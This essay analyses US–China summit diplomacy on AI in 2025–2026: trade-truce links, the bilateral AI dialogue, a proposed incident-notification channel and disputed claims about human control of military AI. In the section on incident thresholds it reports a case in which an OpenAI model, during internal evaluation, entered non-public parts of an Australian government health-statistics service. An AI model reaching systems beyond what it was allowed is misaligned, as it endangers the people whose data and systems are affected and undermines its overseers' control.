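Xi's personal endorsement is the best reason to give the summit texts extra weight, since it can work as an order to officials. But he can also endorse commitments outside these summits. He announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing two weeks before Bletchley, so Wu already had Xi's position to rely on. Xi also sent his own representative to Paris and promoted WAICO himself.

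China can make a legally binding commitment without a summit, as WAICO shows, and it is doubtful that a politically binding one requires a summit. But China has not accepted a text that would force it to change how it builds or uses advanced AI, either outside summits or at Woodside or Lima.

### What the summits added

In Lima, China said something about nuclear weapons that it had declined to say in Seoul two months earlier. This was the best evidence in the AI record up to that point that a summit could change what China would commit to, since Xi could approve a sentence that an arms control official could not. But the Lima sentence was also narrower, and China might have accepted that wording in Seoul if anyone had offered it.

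Summits also produced bilateral arrangements that are hard to make at a large conference. At a UN Security Council meeting on September 23, 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, was still calling for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for rapid reporting systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That same month, Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for such incidents, which two governments can set up without waiting for more than 190 others to agree on what an incident is.

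Still, ministers could sign an agreement to set up a direct line between Washington and Beijing without either president. The multilateral cases do not show whether China would have allowed this, because they were all agreements with larger groups.

The table also suggests that summits may matter as much for securing American commitments as Chinese ones. Under Trump, who rejects global rules on AI, the United States refused the Paris statement, voted against the UN panel and declined to endorse the A Coruña document. China accepted the first two. By 2026, a meeting with Trump may have been the most realistic way to get US agreement to any AI commitment that needed both countries.

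## From Busan to Washington, October 2025–September 2026: AI enters the trade talks

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. They wanted a truce in a trade fight that had spread to chips and to rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China pledged to halt the flow of fentanyl precursors to the United States, stop retaliating against American chip companies, and "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths. In return, Washington cut the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended for a year a new rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

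The White House overstated the rare-earth promise. China had only suspended its controls, and both the suspension and the tariff truce were due to expire on November 10, 2026 (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Eleven months after Busan, the two countries were still working on American complaints about shortages, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

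Trump and Xi reached no specific agreement on AI in Busan. According to the Chinese readout, Xi listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious diseases. Trump said they had discussed chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced ones.

The truce still affected AI indirectly. According to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, each side pledged at Busan not to take steps the other saw as a major escalation. The main examples of such steps were American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a huge hack of American phone networks, because some officials feared that sanctions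 would endanger the trade deal. It adds that Trump said the same month that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. By May 2026 reportedly none had arrived, because the Chinese authorities were restricting purchases.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had worked out most of the truce in Kuala Lumpur a few days before the leaders met in Busan. Chinese officials still name the truce after Kuala Lumpur rather than Busan.

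### Beijing, May 2026: a dialogue without a date

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. When reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry beforehand about plans for official AI talks, a spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the reply implied that diplomats on both sides were already pushing the AI issue forward.

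The leaders themselves seem to have spent little time on AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded from Trump's remarks on the flight home that they had discussed little beyond the idea of working together on AI safety standards. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they had not discussed chip export controls, although Nvidia's chief executive had joined the trip at the last minute.

China announced the agreement to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI four days after Trump left, in answer to a question at a daily briefing. The statement quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date, rank of officials or specific subject for the talks. The summit mandate had as little detail as the one from Woodside.

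The White House had published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) two days earlier. CSIS, writing the following week, found no American counterpart to the Chinese statement. Bessent, however, had been talking about AI in public. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he ranked future talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside the agreements on trade and investment. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

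The AI talks started after about eighteen weeks. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments planned to hold them shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24. He Lifeng and Bessent were in contact in the meantime. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) links to a report of a July video call between them, in which He Lifeng raised concerns about new American trade curbs. Officials also had their leaders' permission to talk about AI, but they left the subject until the next summit was close. The Board of Trade, a new body for managing trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive, took similarly long to start. The leaders agreed on it in May, and the envoys got it working in September. The delay was therefore probably not due to any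 special difficulty with AI.

### Why AI risk became worth discussing

A year earlier, neither government had shown much interest in such talks. The best explanation for the change is Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding security flaws. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released it only to selected users.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, thinks Mythos at least partly explains the momentum before the Beijing summit. She says Chinese officials first took the claims about it for American hype, or for a pretext to deny China access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while China's phone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. This threat was much harder to dismiss than runaway AI, which Chinese delegates in Geneva had treated as academic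 two years earlier.

The change also appears in Chinese writing from the week of the summit. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of fast-growing capabilities and warned about loss of control over AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University feared that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She considered a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan also wanted incident reporting and early warning, provided that China was not "folded passively" into American rules. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects these views and cautions that they are not official policy. They still show that the idea behind the AI incident channel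 was circulating in Beijing four months before Bessent proposed it, so Chinese officials did not have to treat it as purely American.

Bessent's focus on non-state actors was politically useful to the administration, which had mocked talks on AI safety but could now hold some without accepting limits on American companies. In September it was still rejecting calls from the AI industry to slow down, arguing that China would catch up. Several AI executives wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, as Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. Talks with Beijing partly gave those executives what they wanted, although no official is on record as giving this as a reason for the talks.

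According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China set up partnerships with 28 countries at its Shanghai conference in July. This is weak evidence of American motives, because Chinese state media have an interest in portraying the United States as the side that needed the talks.

China was willing to discuss misuse and cyberattacks, which could hurt it whoever won the AI race, but not to slow AI development. In the week before the New York talks, its Foreign Ministry criticised the American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering".

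### New York: eight hours on trade and AI

The envoys met on Sunday, September 20, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. The bank lent them rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown. Bessent and Greer led the American side. He Lifeng came with Li Chenggang, who had just been promoted to a senior trade post. The talks lasted about eight hours, and Bessent and He Lifeng also spoke one-on-one, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP report.

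Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. In ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story, he argues for moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers. He also said the two sides were discussing a "US-China AI dialogue". Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, quotes him as saying the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing".

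The Chinese side said much less. Its delegation gave no briefing, though Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and that AI had come up. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one short sentence on AI, after three paragraphs on trade. Stanciuc pointed out the next morning that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the American proposal. The two sides had agreed to meet again on AI but had not set a date, place or format.

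Four days later, on September 24, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry gave the talks a more formal status. He said, according to Global Times, that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, the official name for the Bessent–He talks, which had reached their eighth round. It was the first only under that mechanism, since officials had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva. The spokesperson made the statement in the afternoon in Beijing, some hours before Trump and Xi were scheduled to talk at the White House, so China's government was describing an AI dialogue as under way before the leaders had met to establish it.

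Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China had made these controls its main complaint in Geneva, but in 2026 it agreed to talk about AI twice without getting them on the agenda. That counts against the idea that the controls prevented an agreement in 2024. China may have cared less about discussing them because the truce already discouraged new ones, or because it had other things to gain in New York, above all an extension of the truce. It may also have become more worried about AI.

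### What changed when trade negotiators took over

In Geneva, a department head from China's Foreign Ministry had met officials from the National Security Council and the State Department. The talks moved to Bessent and He partly because Bessent was already handling China. A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China", so it made sense for Bessent to lead. Bessent also had some background in AI, having helped to repair relations between Anthropic and the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon. Banks and other operators of critical infrastructure reportedly trusted him.

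The change brought in two officials with a great deal of authority. Bessent is a cabinet secretary who reports directly to Trump. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, has known Xi for decades and, as a vice premier, outranks the ministers of industry and science. He is also one of the most senior members of the State Council, which decides on agreements that involve several ministries. He Lifeng could get ministries to accept a proposal or take it directly to Xi, whereas a department head from the Foreign Ministry could only have passed it upward.

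By September, the new envoys also had a working relationship from months of bargaining over tariffs, rare earths and farm goods, and each had some idea of what the other could deliver. In principle, one side could now make a concession on AI in return for one on trade, which the Geneva delegations had no power to arrange. However, no one has reported such an exchange, and the item China would have valued most was not open to negotiation.

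Handling AI through the trade talks meant having less AI expertise in the room, though it is hard to say how much less. The four officials whom both sides named were specialists in finance and trade. Working-level teams continued on Monday and may have included people who knew AI well, but neither government said who was in them. China staffed its May 2025 AI dialogue with Britain differently. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, and officials from the science ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the internet regulator also took part, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If a Chinese model got out of control, those bodies would have to explain to American officials how it happened.

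Neither envoy had authority over the armed forces. At the September summit, the two governments dealt with military communication separately, promising to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It is not obvious which of the two arrangements would apply if an AI system caused an incident at a military base.

Putting an AI Dialogue under the trade talks also creates a risk that it would stop if the tariff truce collapsed, much as cooperation on narcotics stopped in 2022 over Taiwan. But it could last longer than a separate dialogue, because both governments badly want the trade talks to continue.

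### Two texts from Washington

Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25. The White House released a fact sheet late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published a list of eight outcomes the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official English text of the list, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages from both governments.

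| | White House fact sheet | Chinese outcome list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
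| Direct line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages have three sentences each and match almost word for word, so officials must have agreed on a common text. Woodside, Geneva and the Beijing summit had produced nothing similar on civilian AI. The Chinese version also includes the word "risks", which China had left out of its Woodside and Lima readouts and its May announcement. By the standards for weighing diplomatic texts, this is good evidence of a political agreement, though not a legal one.

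The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound fake, and wants everyone to say "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list, published hours later, says "AI" throughout. Either Xi agreed only to let the Americans use their own word, or the White House claimed an agreement that did not exist. The term could also cause confusion, because specialists normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and no one intends to limit the channel to those.

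The difference between "by" and "in" is less important. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one, while one in mid-November would satisfy both on the ordinary reading. The Korea Times took the date to refer to the leaders' planned meeting in Shenzhen that month, so the next AI talks were again tied to a summit. The word "next" matters more, because both governments announced the creation of a dialogue and in the following sentence gave the date of its *next* exchange, which makes sense only if they counted New York as the first.

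The Chinese list also treats AI and trade differently. On trade, the two heads of state "endorse the outcomes" of their teams' work and "give instructions that they be implemented", but the AI item has no such instruction. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) presents all eight items as a consensus of the two leaders, so a Chinese official could still cite Xi's authority for the AI Dialogue. Still, officials working on the incident channel have slightly weaker backing than the direct order given to those working on the tariff cuts. This difference may not mean much, since the drafters may just have had more trade measures ready to carry out.

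Both texts promise to set up a line, but neither defines an incident or requires either government to report one. This matters because some of the most serious incidents could be deliberate. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely automated hacking campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to attackers linked to China. When a reporter asked Trump in May whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said Xi had brought up American ones, and added, "what they do, we do too". Neither government is likely to use the line to report its own spying. It would be more useful in the case that worried Xiao, in which a system malfunctions and the other country has to decide quickly whether it is under attack.

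### Main result, or nothing new?

Many news organisations put the AI channel in their headlines, including Naharnet, whose *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the visit as having more pomp than substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also found no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts saw value in working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, had called the notification mechanism a precedent for other countries before China accepted it. Berkowitz mentions comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", but notes that no one had said which incidents would justify a call.

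The channel stood out because much of the rest was already familiar. The leaders extended the Kuala Lumpur truce and endorsed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, a figure that had been under discussion since May. The White House also announced that China planned to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in each of the next two years, but this plan is not on the Chinese list. The remaining Chinese items included two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta and a reminder that the two countries had been allies in the Second World War.

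Greer was less impressed by the AI result. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. Mills writes for a small website, so the quotation should be treated with some caution. The article also describes the notification mechanism as still under discussion, which suggests that Greer spoke before the fact sheet came out. If he did say it, the remark does not necessarily contradict the announcement. Greer had attended the talks in New York, and a dialogue and a channel that the envoys had discussed on Sunday were hardly new to him by the end of the week.

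Trump and Xi do not seem to have moved closer on the substance of AI policy either. Mills reports that Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is". Xi repeated that AI must remain under human control.

### The envoys' work and the leaders' part in it

The envoys did most of the visible preparation. Bessent named the dialogue and proposed the channel on September 20, and both appeared in the leaders' texts five days later. There is no report that Trump and Xi bargained over the wording or added anything to it. Taken by itself, the Washington summit fits the stage view, in which leaders announce what officials have prepared.

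China had not publicly accepted the channel when the New York talks ended, but it had by September 26. The working-level teams may have settled it on Monday, or He Lifeng may have had Xi's consent in advance and kept quiet so that Xi could announce it. Xi may also have agreed when the two leaders discussed it on Thursday. The public record doesn't rule out any of these explanations, but the first two require fewer assumptions, since the proposal was modest and Chinese experts had been recommending something like it since May.

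The agreement needed Trump's approval as well as Xi's. Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026), in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, cite sources who said on September 21 that the decision on the American side was Trump's. Bessent had publicly proposed the channel but could not conclude the agreement himself. American officials were also waiting for their leader, a reliance often treated as peculiar to China's system.

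The summits seem to have mattered most for their timing. The Beijing summit allowed officials to discuss AI, which the Trump administration had previously shown no interest in doing. The Washington summit gave them a deadline for producing something, without which the four to eight weeks that Bessent expected might have stretched well beyond eighteen weeks. Trump and Xi did not have to negotiate about AI in person for either of these things to happen, and another firm deadline might have worked as well. But it is hard to think of another event in 2026 that would have made both governments want an AI agreement in the same week.

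The haste may have left the channel poorly defined. The envoys had one Sunday to discuss AI, rare earths, tariffs and much else, and they agreed on a channel before they had agreed on its purpose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the two governments had still not said who would answer the channel.

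## Shenzhen and after, October–December 2026: a third summit and undefined promises

After the September summit, officials had to hold another exchange of the AI Dialogue in November and set up the AI incident channel. By December 5 there was no public record that they had done either.

### The November exchange

China's Foreign Ministry at first sounded willing to continue the AI Dialogue with the United States. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on September 28 a reporter asked the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, whether the Dialogue was enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said that China wanted to keep talking through it, but that the UN should be the main channel for global rules.

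Ten days later, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told the reporter to ask China's "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service. She probably meant the Commerce Ministry, which had announced the September talks in New York as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. Her answer may have been a routine deflection, but it fits a shift away from the Foreign Ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024.

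In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest account of the talks' purpose. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected them to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology. This agenda was more concrete than that of the September texts, which mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. But EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not include these subjects.

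Chinese officials described a different aim. On October 23, Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump opposes global rules on AI. The two governments had agreed on almost identical wording in September, but they still wanted different things from the talks, as they had in Geneva.

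On November 17, EconoTimes found that neither government had announced a date. No later public report shows that the exchange took place, and it is unknown who would have attended. Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen, where Bessent went with Trump, and counted that as the exchange. They may also have met quietly later in the month. China's Commerce Ministry took four days to mention the September talks, so a short silence is weak evidence that no meeting took place. However, both governments had published the month in advance and would probably have wanted credit for keeping to it. Most likely, they postponed the exchange or it was too minor to announce.

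### A channel without public rules

In the same speech, Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). So the channel was still unfinished more than six weeks after the leaders announced it. Neither government has said publicly who staffs it, which incidents qualify, or what should happen after an alert.

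EconoTimes separately reported a case that shows why a threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. It is unclear whether Washington should tell Beijing about such a case, since the affected system was not Chinese and the damage seems to have been small. But if the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese officials could easily have taken it for an American cyberattack. Without an agreed threshold, each government would decide for itself whether to notify the other, probably under pressure.

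In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack. A government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, whether to disconnect its own systems, and whether to retaliate. If the caller cannot explain what the model did, the call may increase suspicion.

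The two governments may have settled some of this in private. States have good reasons not to publish the phone numbers and duty rosters of a crisis line. But a secret threshold would work less well, because AI companies would usually notice an incident first and would need to know when to tell their government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

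### The November chip rule

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Earlier controls dealt mainly with chips sold to China, but the new rule also covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

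Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the administration had "curtailed" this remote access. Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but he said Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

The Busan truce was meant to discourage new chip controls, but Xi met Trump anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Chinese anger over chips evidently did not stop Xi from meeting Trump or raising AI risks with him, but it may have made him less willing to offer anything on AI.

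The timing also made the rule of little use in bargaining. In 2015 and 2018 the United States had held back sanctions or tariffs while it bargained, but in November 2026 it announced the rule before the leaders had talked. The Trump administration could still have offered to withdraw the rule, but there is no report that it did so in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI.

China also objected to a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. When a reporter asked about it on November 16, Mao said that governments should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive" small circles, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

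### Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They also talked about trade, farm goods, Taiwan and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, so they can't have spent long on AI. Three different accounts of what they said about it appeared within two days.

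| Claim | Who made it, and where | What the other government said |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI are good | Trump, to NBC, November 19 | Xinhua reported Xi's worry about security risks but did not mention guardrails |
| Humans must be involved in major military actions | Bessent, to CNBC, November 20 | No known Chinese statement repeats this |
| AI must always remain under human control | Xi, in Xinhua's report, November 19 | Bessent had named human judgment as an American aim on November 10 |

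Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in super intelligence, or "SI". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the quotes may be slightly off. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that he said the two leaders agreed guardrails were good.

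This claim has the least content of the three, because Trump himself said it had no definition. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, so his tone had changed a little. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. A "minimum" that suits him might require only what American companies already do.

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article reliably records what the Chinese government wants people to know Xi said, but it is not evidence of an agreement. Xinhua used the word "agreed" for only one item, a plan of action for the relationship as a whole, and presented the remark on AI as Xi's own. Xi had already called for human control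 in Washington in September, and Wang Yi had done so in October.

Bessent made the boldest claim, telling CNBC that the agreement was among the major achievements of Trump's trip, AsiaOne reports. If he was right, Xi had accepted a limit on the military use of AI that went well beyond the Lima statement on human control, which covered only nuclear weapons.

### How far to believe Bessent

Bessent was well placed to know, since he led the American side of the AI talks and had just returned from Shenzhen. His earlier reports of what China had accepted had also proved partly accurate. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that, within days of the Beijing summit in May, Guo confirmed Bessent's remarks about an AI dialogue. In September, China put the incident channel on its outcome list six days after Bessent publicly proposed it.

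But in May China confirmed only the dialogue, not the protocols that Bessent had described. There was no known Chinese confirmation in the two weeks after his November 20 interview. China took less time in both earlier cases, so the silence is some evidence against his version.

He also had reasons to make the meeting sound productive. Trump's party had lost control of Congress that month, and Reuters concluded that the trip had produced few tangible victories. A safety agreement with China was one of the few results the administration could cite.

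Another problem is that he described the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. If a general ordered a large drone attack and the drones chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the last version because a human launched it, but the drones' choices would breach the first. In an agreed text, the two governments would have had to choose between these versions or visibly avoid the question.

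China's silence is odd because Bessent's version is close to what China already says. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, said that humans must come first in military uses of AI and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. China Daily (2026) reports that he was answering a question about American military AI, and that he criticised letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. If Trump had accepted this principle, Chinese officials could have presented it as a success for Xi. Perhaps they did not want to tie the armed forces to a promise made to an American president, or perhaps there was no agreement of the kind Bessent described.

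The simplest explanation is that Xi made his general remark about human control, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent presented the exchange as a military commitment. This is only a guess, but it fits all three accounts. If it is right, China took no new position at the summit, since its defence ministry had already gone at least as far in March.

News coverage can make such a claim look firmer than it is. AsiaOne's headline attributed the agreement to Bessent. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) omitted the attribution from its headline, although the article noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Someone who read only the second headline would think that both governments had announced the agreement.

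### The declaration with Putin

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, and the three leaders issued a joint "peace declaration". Unlike Bessent's claim, the declaration has a text that all the governments involved accepted, but its contents are much weaker. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers from January 2022. They also said they would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but gave no timetable. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply.

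Reuters reported nothing about AI in the declaration. The declaration deals with UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts, and it reaffirms the line on nuclear war, but no report says that it mentions human control over nuclear weapons. The declaration would have been an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence and ask Russia, which had opposed it by Sullivan's account, to join. It is not known whether anyone proposed this. Since the three leaders were looking for words they could all accept, the sentence's absence suggests that it was not a priority for any of them, or that Russia still objected.

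China has always refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals, but the promised dialogue on nuclear risk could be useful because it would give officials somewhere to discuss AI in early-warning systems, which the Lima sentence left out. Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the line on nuclear war but wanted action as well as rhetoric.

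### Three summits in seven months

Frequent summits in 2026 do not appear to have consistently led to more specific commitments on AI. In May, China agreed only to an undated dialogue. The second summit added detail, and by late September the two governments had matching texts and a plan for an incident channel. The third summit, in Shenzhen, is not known to have produced any joint wording on AI, and neither Trump's guardrails nor Bessent's military agreement specified how the channel or the Dialogue should work.

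Preparation probably explains much of the difference. Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed AI in New York just before the Washington summit, but there is no public record of a comparable session on AI before the Shenzhen summit only eight weeks later. On trade, by contrast, Ng reports that the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that its agricultural working group was due to meet soon for the first time. In September, the leaders also gave an explicit instruction to carry out the trade results but none for the AI results, which may have made a difference. Trade negotiators also had far more practice working together.

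Even so, AI was not the only area that lacked progress, since the trade talks did not produce a final deal in Shenzhen either. American officials had said before the trip that they would not announce agreements from the Board of Trade. After three summits, the two governments had still not finished the tariff cuts they had been discussing since May.

Frequent summits may even weaken the pressure to make hard decisions, because a leader who will see his counterpart again in four weeks loses little by waiting, and officials can save an announcement for the next meeting. By contrast, Chinese ministries put the class-wide fentanyl ban in place after the Buenos Aires dinner without another meeting between the two leaders, because they had a specific decision to carry out and the legal power to do it. The officials working on AI in November 2026 had a much vaguer task.

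Three meetings are too few to prove much, and Shenzhen was unusual because Xi was also hosting APEC and a summit with Putin. According to Xinhua's *王毅介绍亚太经合组织第三十三次领导人非正式会议及相关活动成果* (2026), Wang Yi told reporters that the APEC meeting had agreed on a statement about using AI and other new technologies to create jobs and improve public services. Those aims were easier to agree on than what counts as a serious incident.

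### Plans for Miami

The next chance for Trump and Xi to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

Trump told Fox News that he expected Xi to attend the G20 summit in Miami, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026), published on December 5. His statement is good evidence of American plans but not a Chinese confirmation. China usually announces Xi's foreign trips only shortly before he leaves, so even a long silence from Beijing would be only weak evidence that he was not going.

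Trade seems likely to dominate the meeting. Reuters expected the two governments to leave the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for Miami. The truce expires on January 10, 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington will test the relationship. The two governments have set no comparable deadline for AI. The only date in the September texts was November, and the governments have not announced another.

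## What officials can settle with and without the leaders' backing

If Trump and Xi meet in Miami, they could give their officials clearer instructions on AI than they gave in September. They could leave most of an agreement to those officials, who can write a list of risks or plan a series of meetings at least as well as a president can. The harder question in Beijing is which tasks officials may complete themselves and which they must refer to their superiors.

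### Seven tasks

| Task | Who can settle it for China | What would need a new decision by the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risks | Officials alone | Little, unless the list touches nuclear forces |
| Agreeing definitions | Officials alone, for technical terms | Terms that restrict military AI |
| Drafting text | Officials alone when renewing an old agreement, with a summit mandate for a new one on AI | Approval of any serious commitment |
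| Setting incident thresholds | Officials with a summit mandate | Coverage of the armed forces or spy agencies |
| Staffing a channel | Officials with a summit mandate | Permission to answer without asking superiors |
| Exchanging test methods | Officials alone for published methods, with a summit mandate for the rest | Access to unreleased models |
| Reviewing compliance | Officials, once a forum exists | Inspections or penalties |

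China does not publish a list of what its officials can settle without the leaders' backing. The division described here is based on China's treaty law, its Party rules and how its officials behave in other fields, so parts of it are informed guesses. Xi could give Chinese officials any permission they need without a summit, but American officials need permission too, and a summit mandate covers both sides at once.

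Chinese officials can safely name AI risks because Xi has already named several, and repeating his points to Americans concedes nothing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that in a July speech in Shanghai, Xi called for early warning systems and for preventing malicious use of AI.

Technical definitions are nearly as easy to settle. Engineers from both countries already write AI standards in a joint international committee called SC 42. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, suggests using the committee to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities before governments decide what to do about them. The meaning of "human control" is harder to agree on. A definition that required a person to approve every target would rule out some weapons, and the Foreign Ministry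 could not accept that on behalf of the armed forces.

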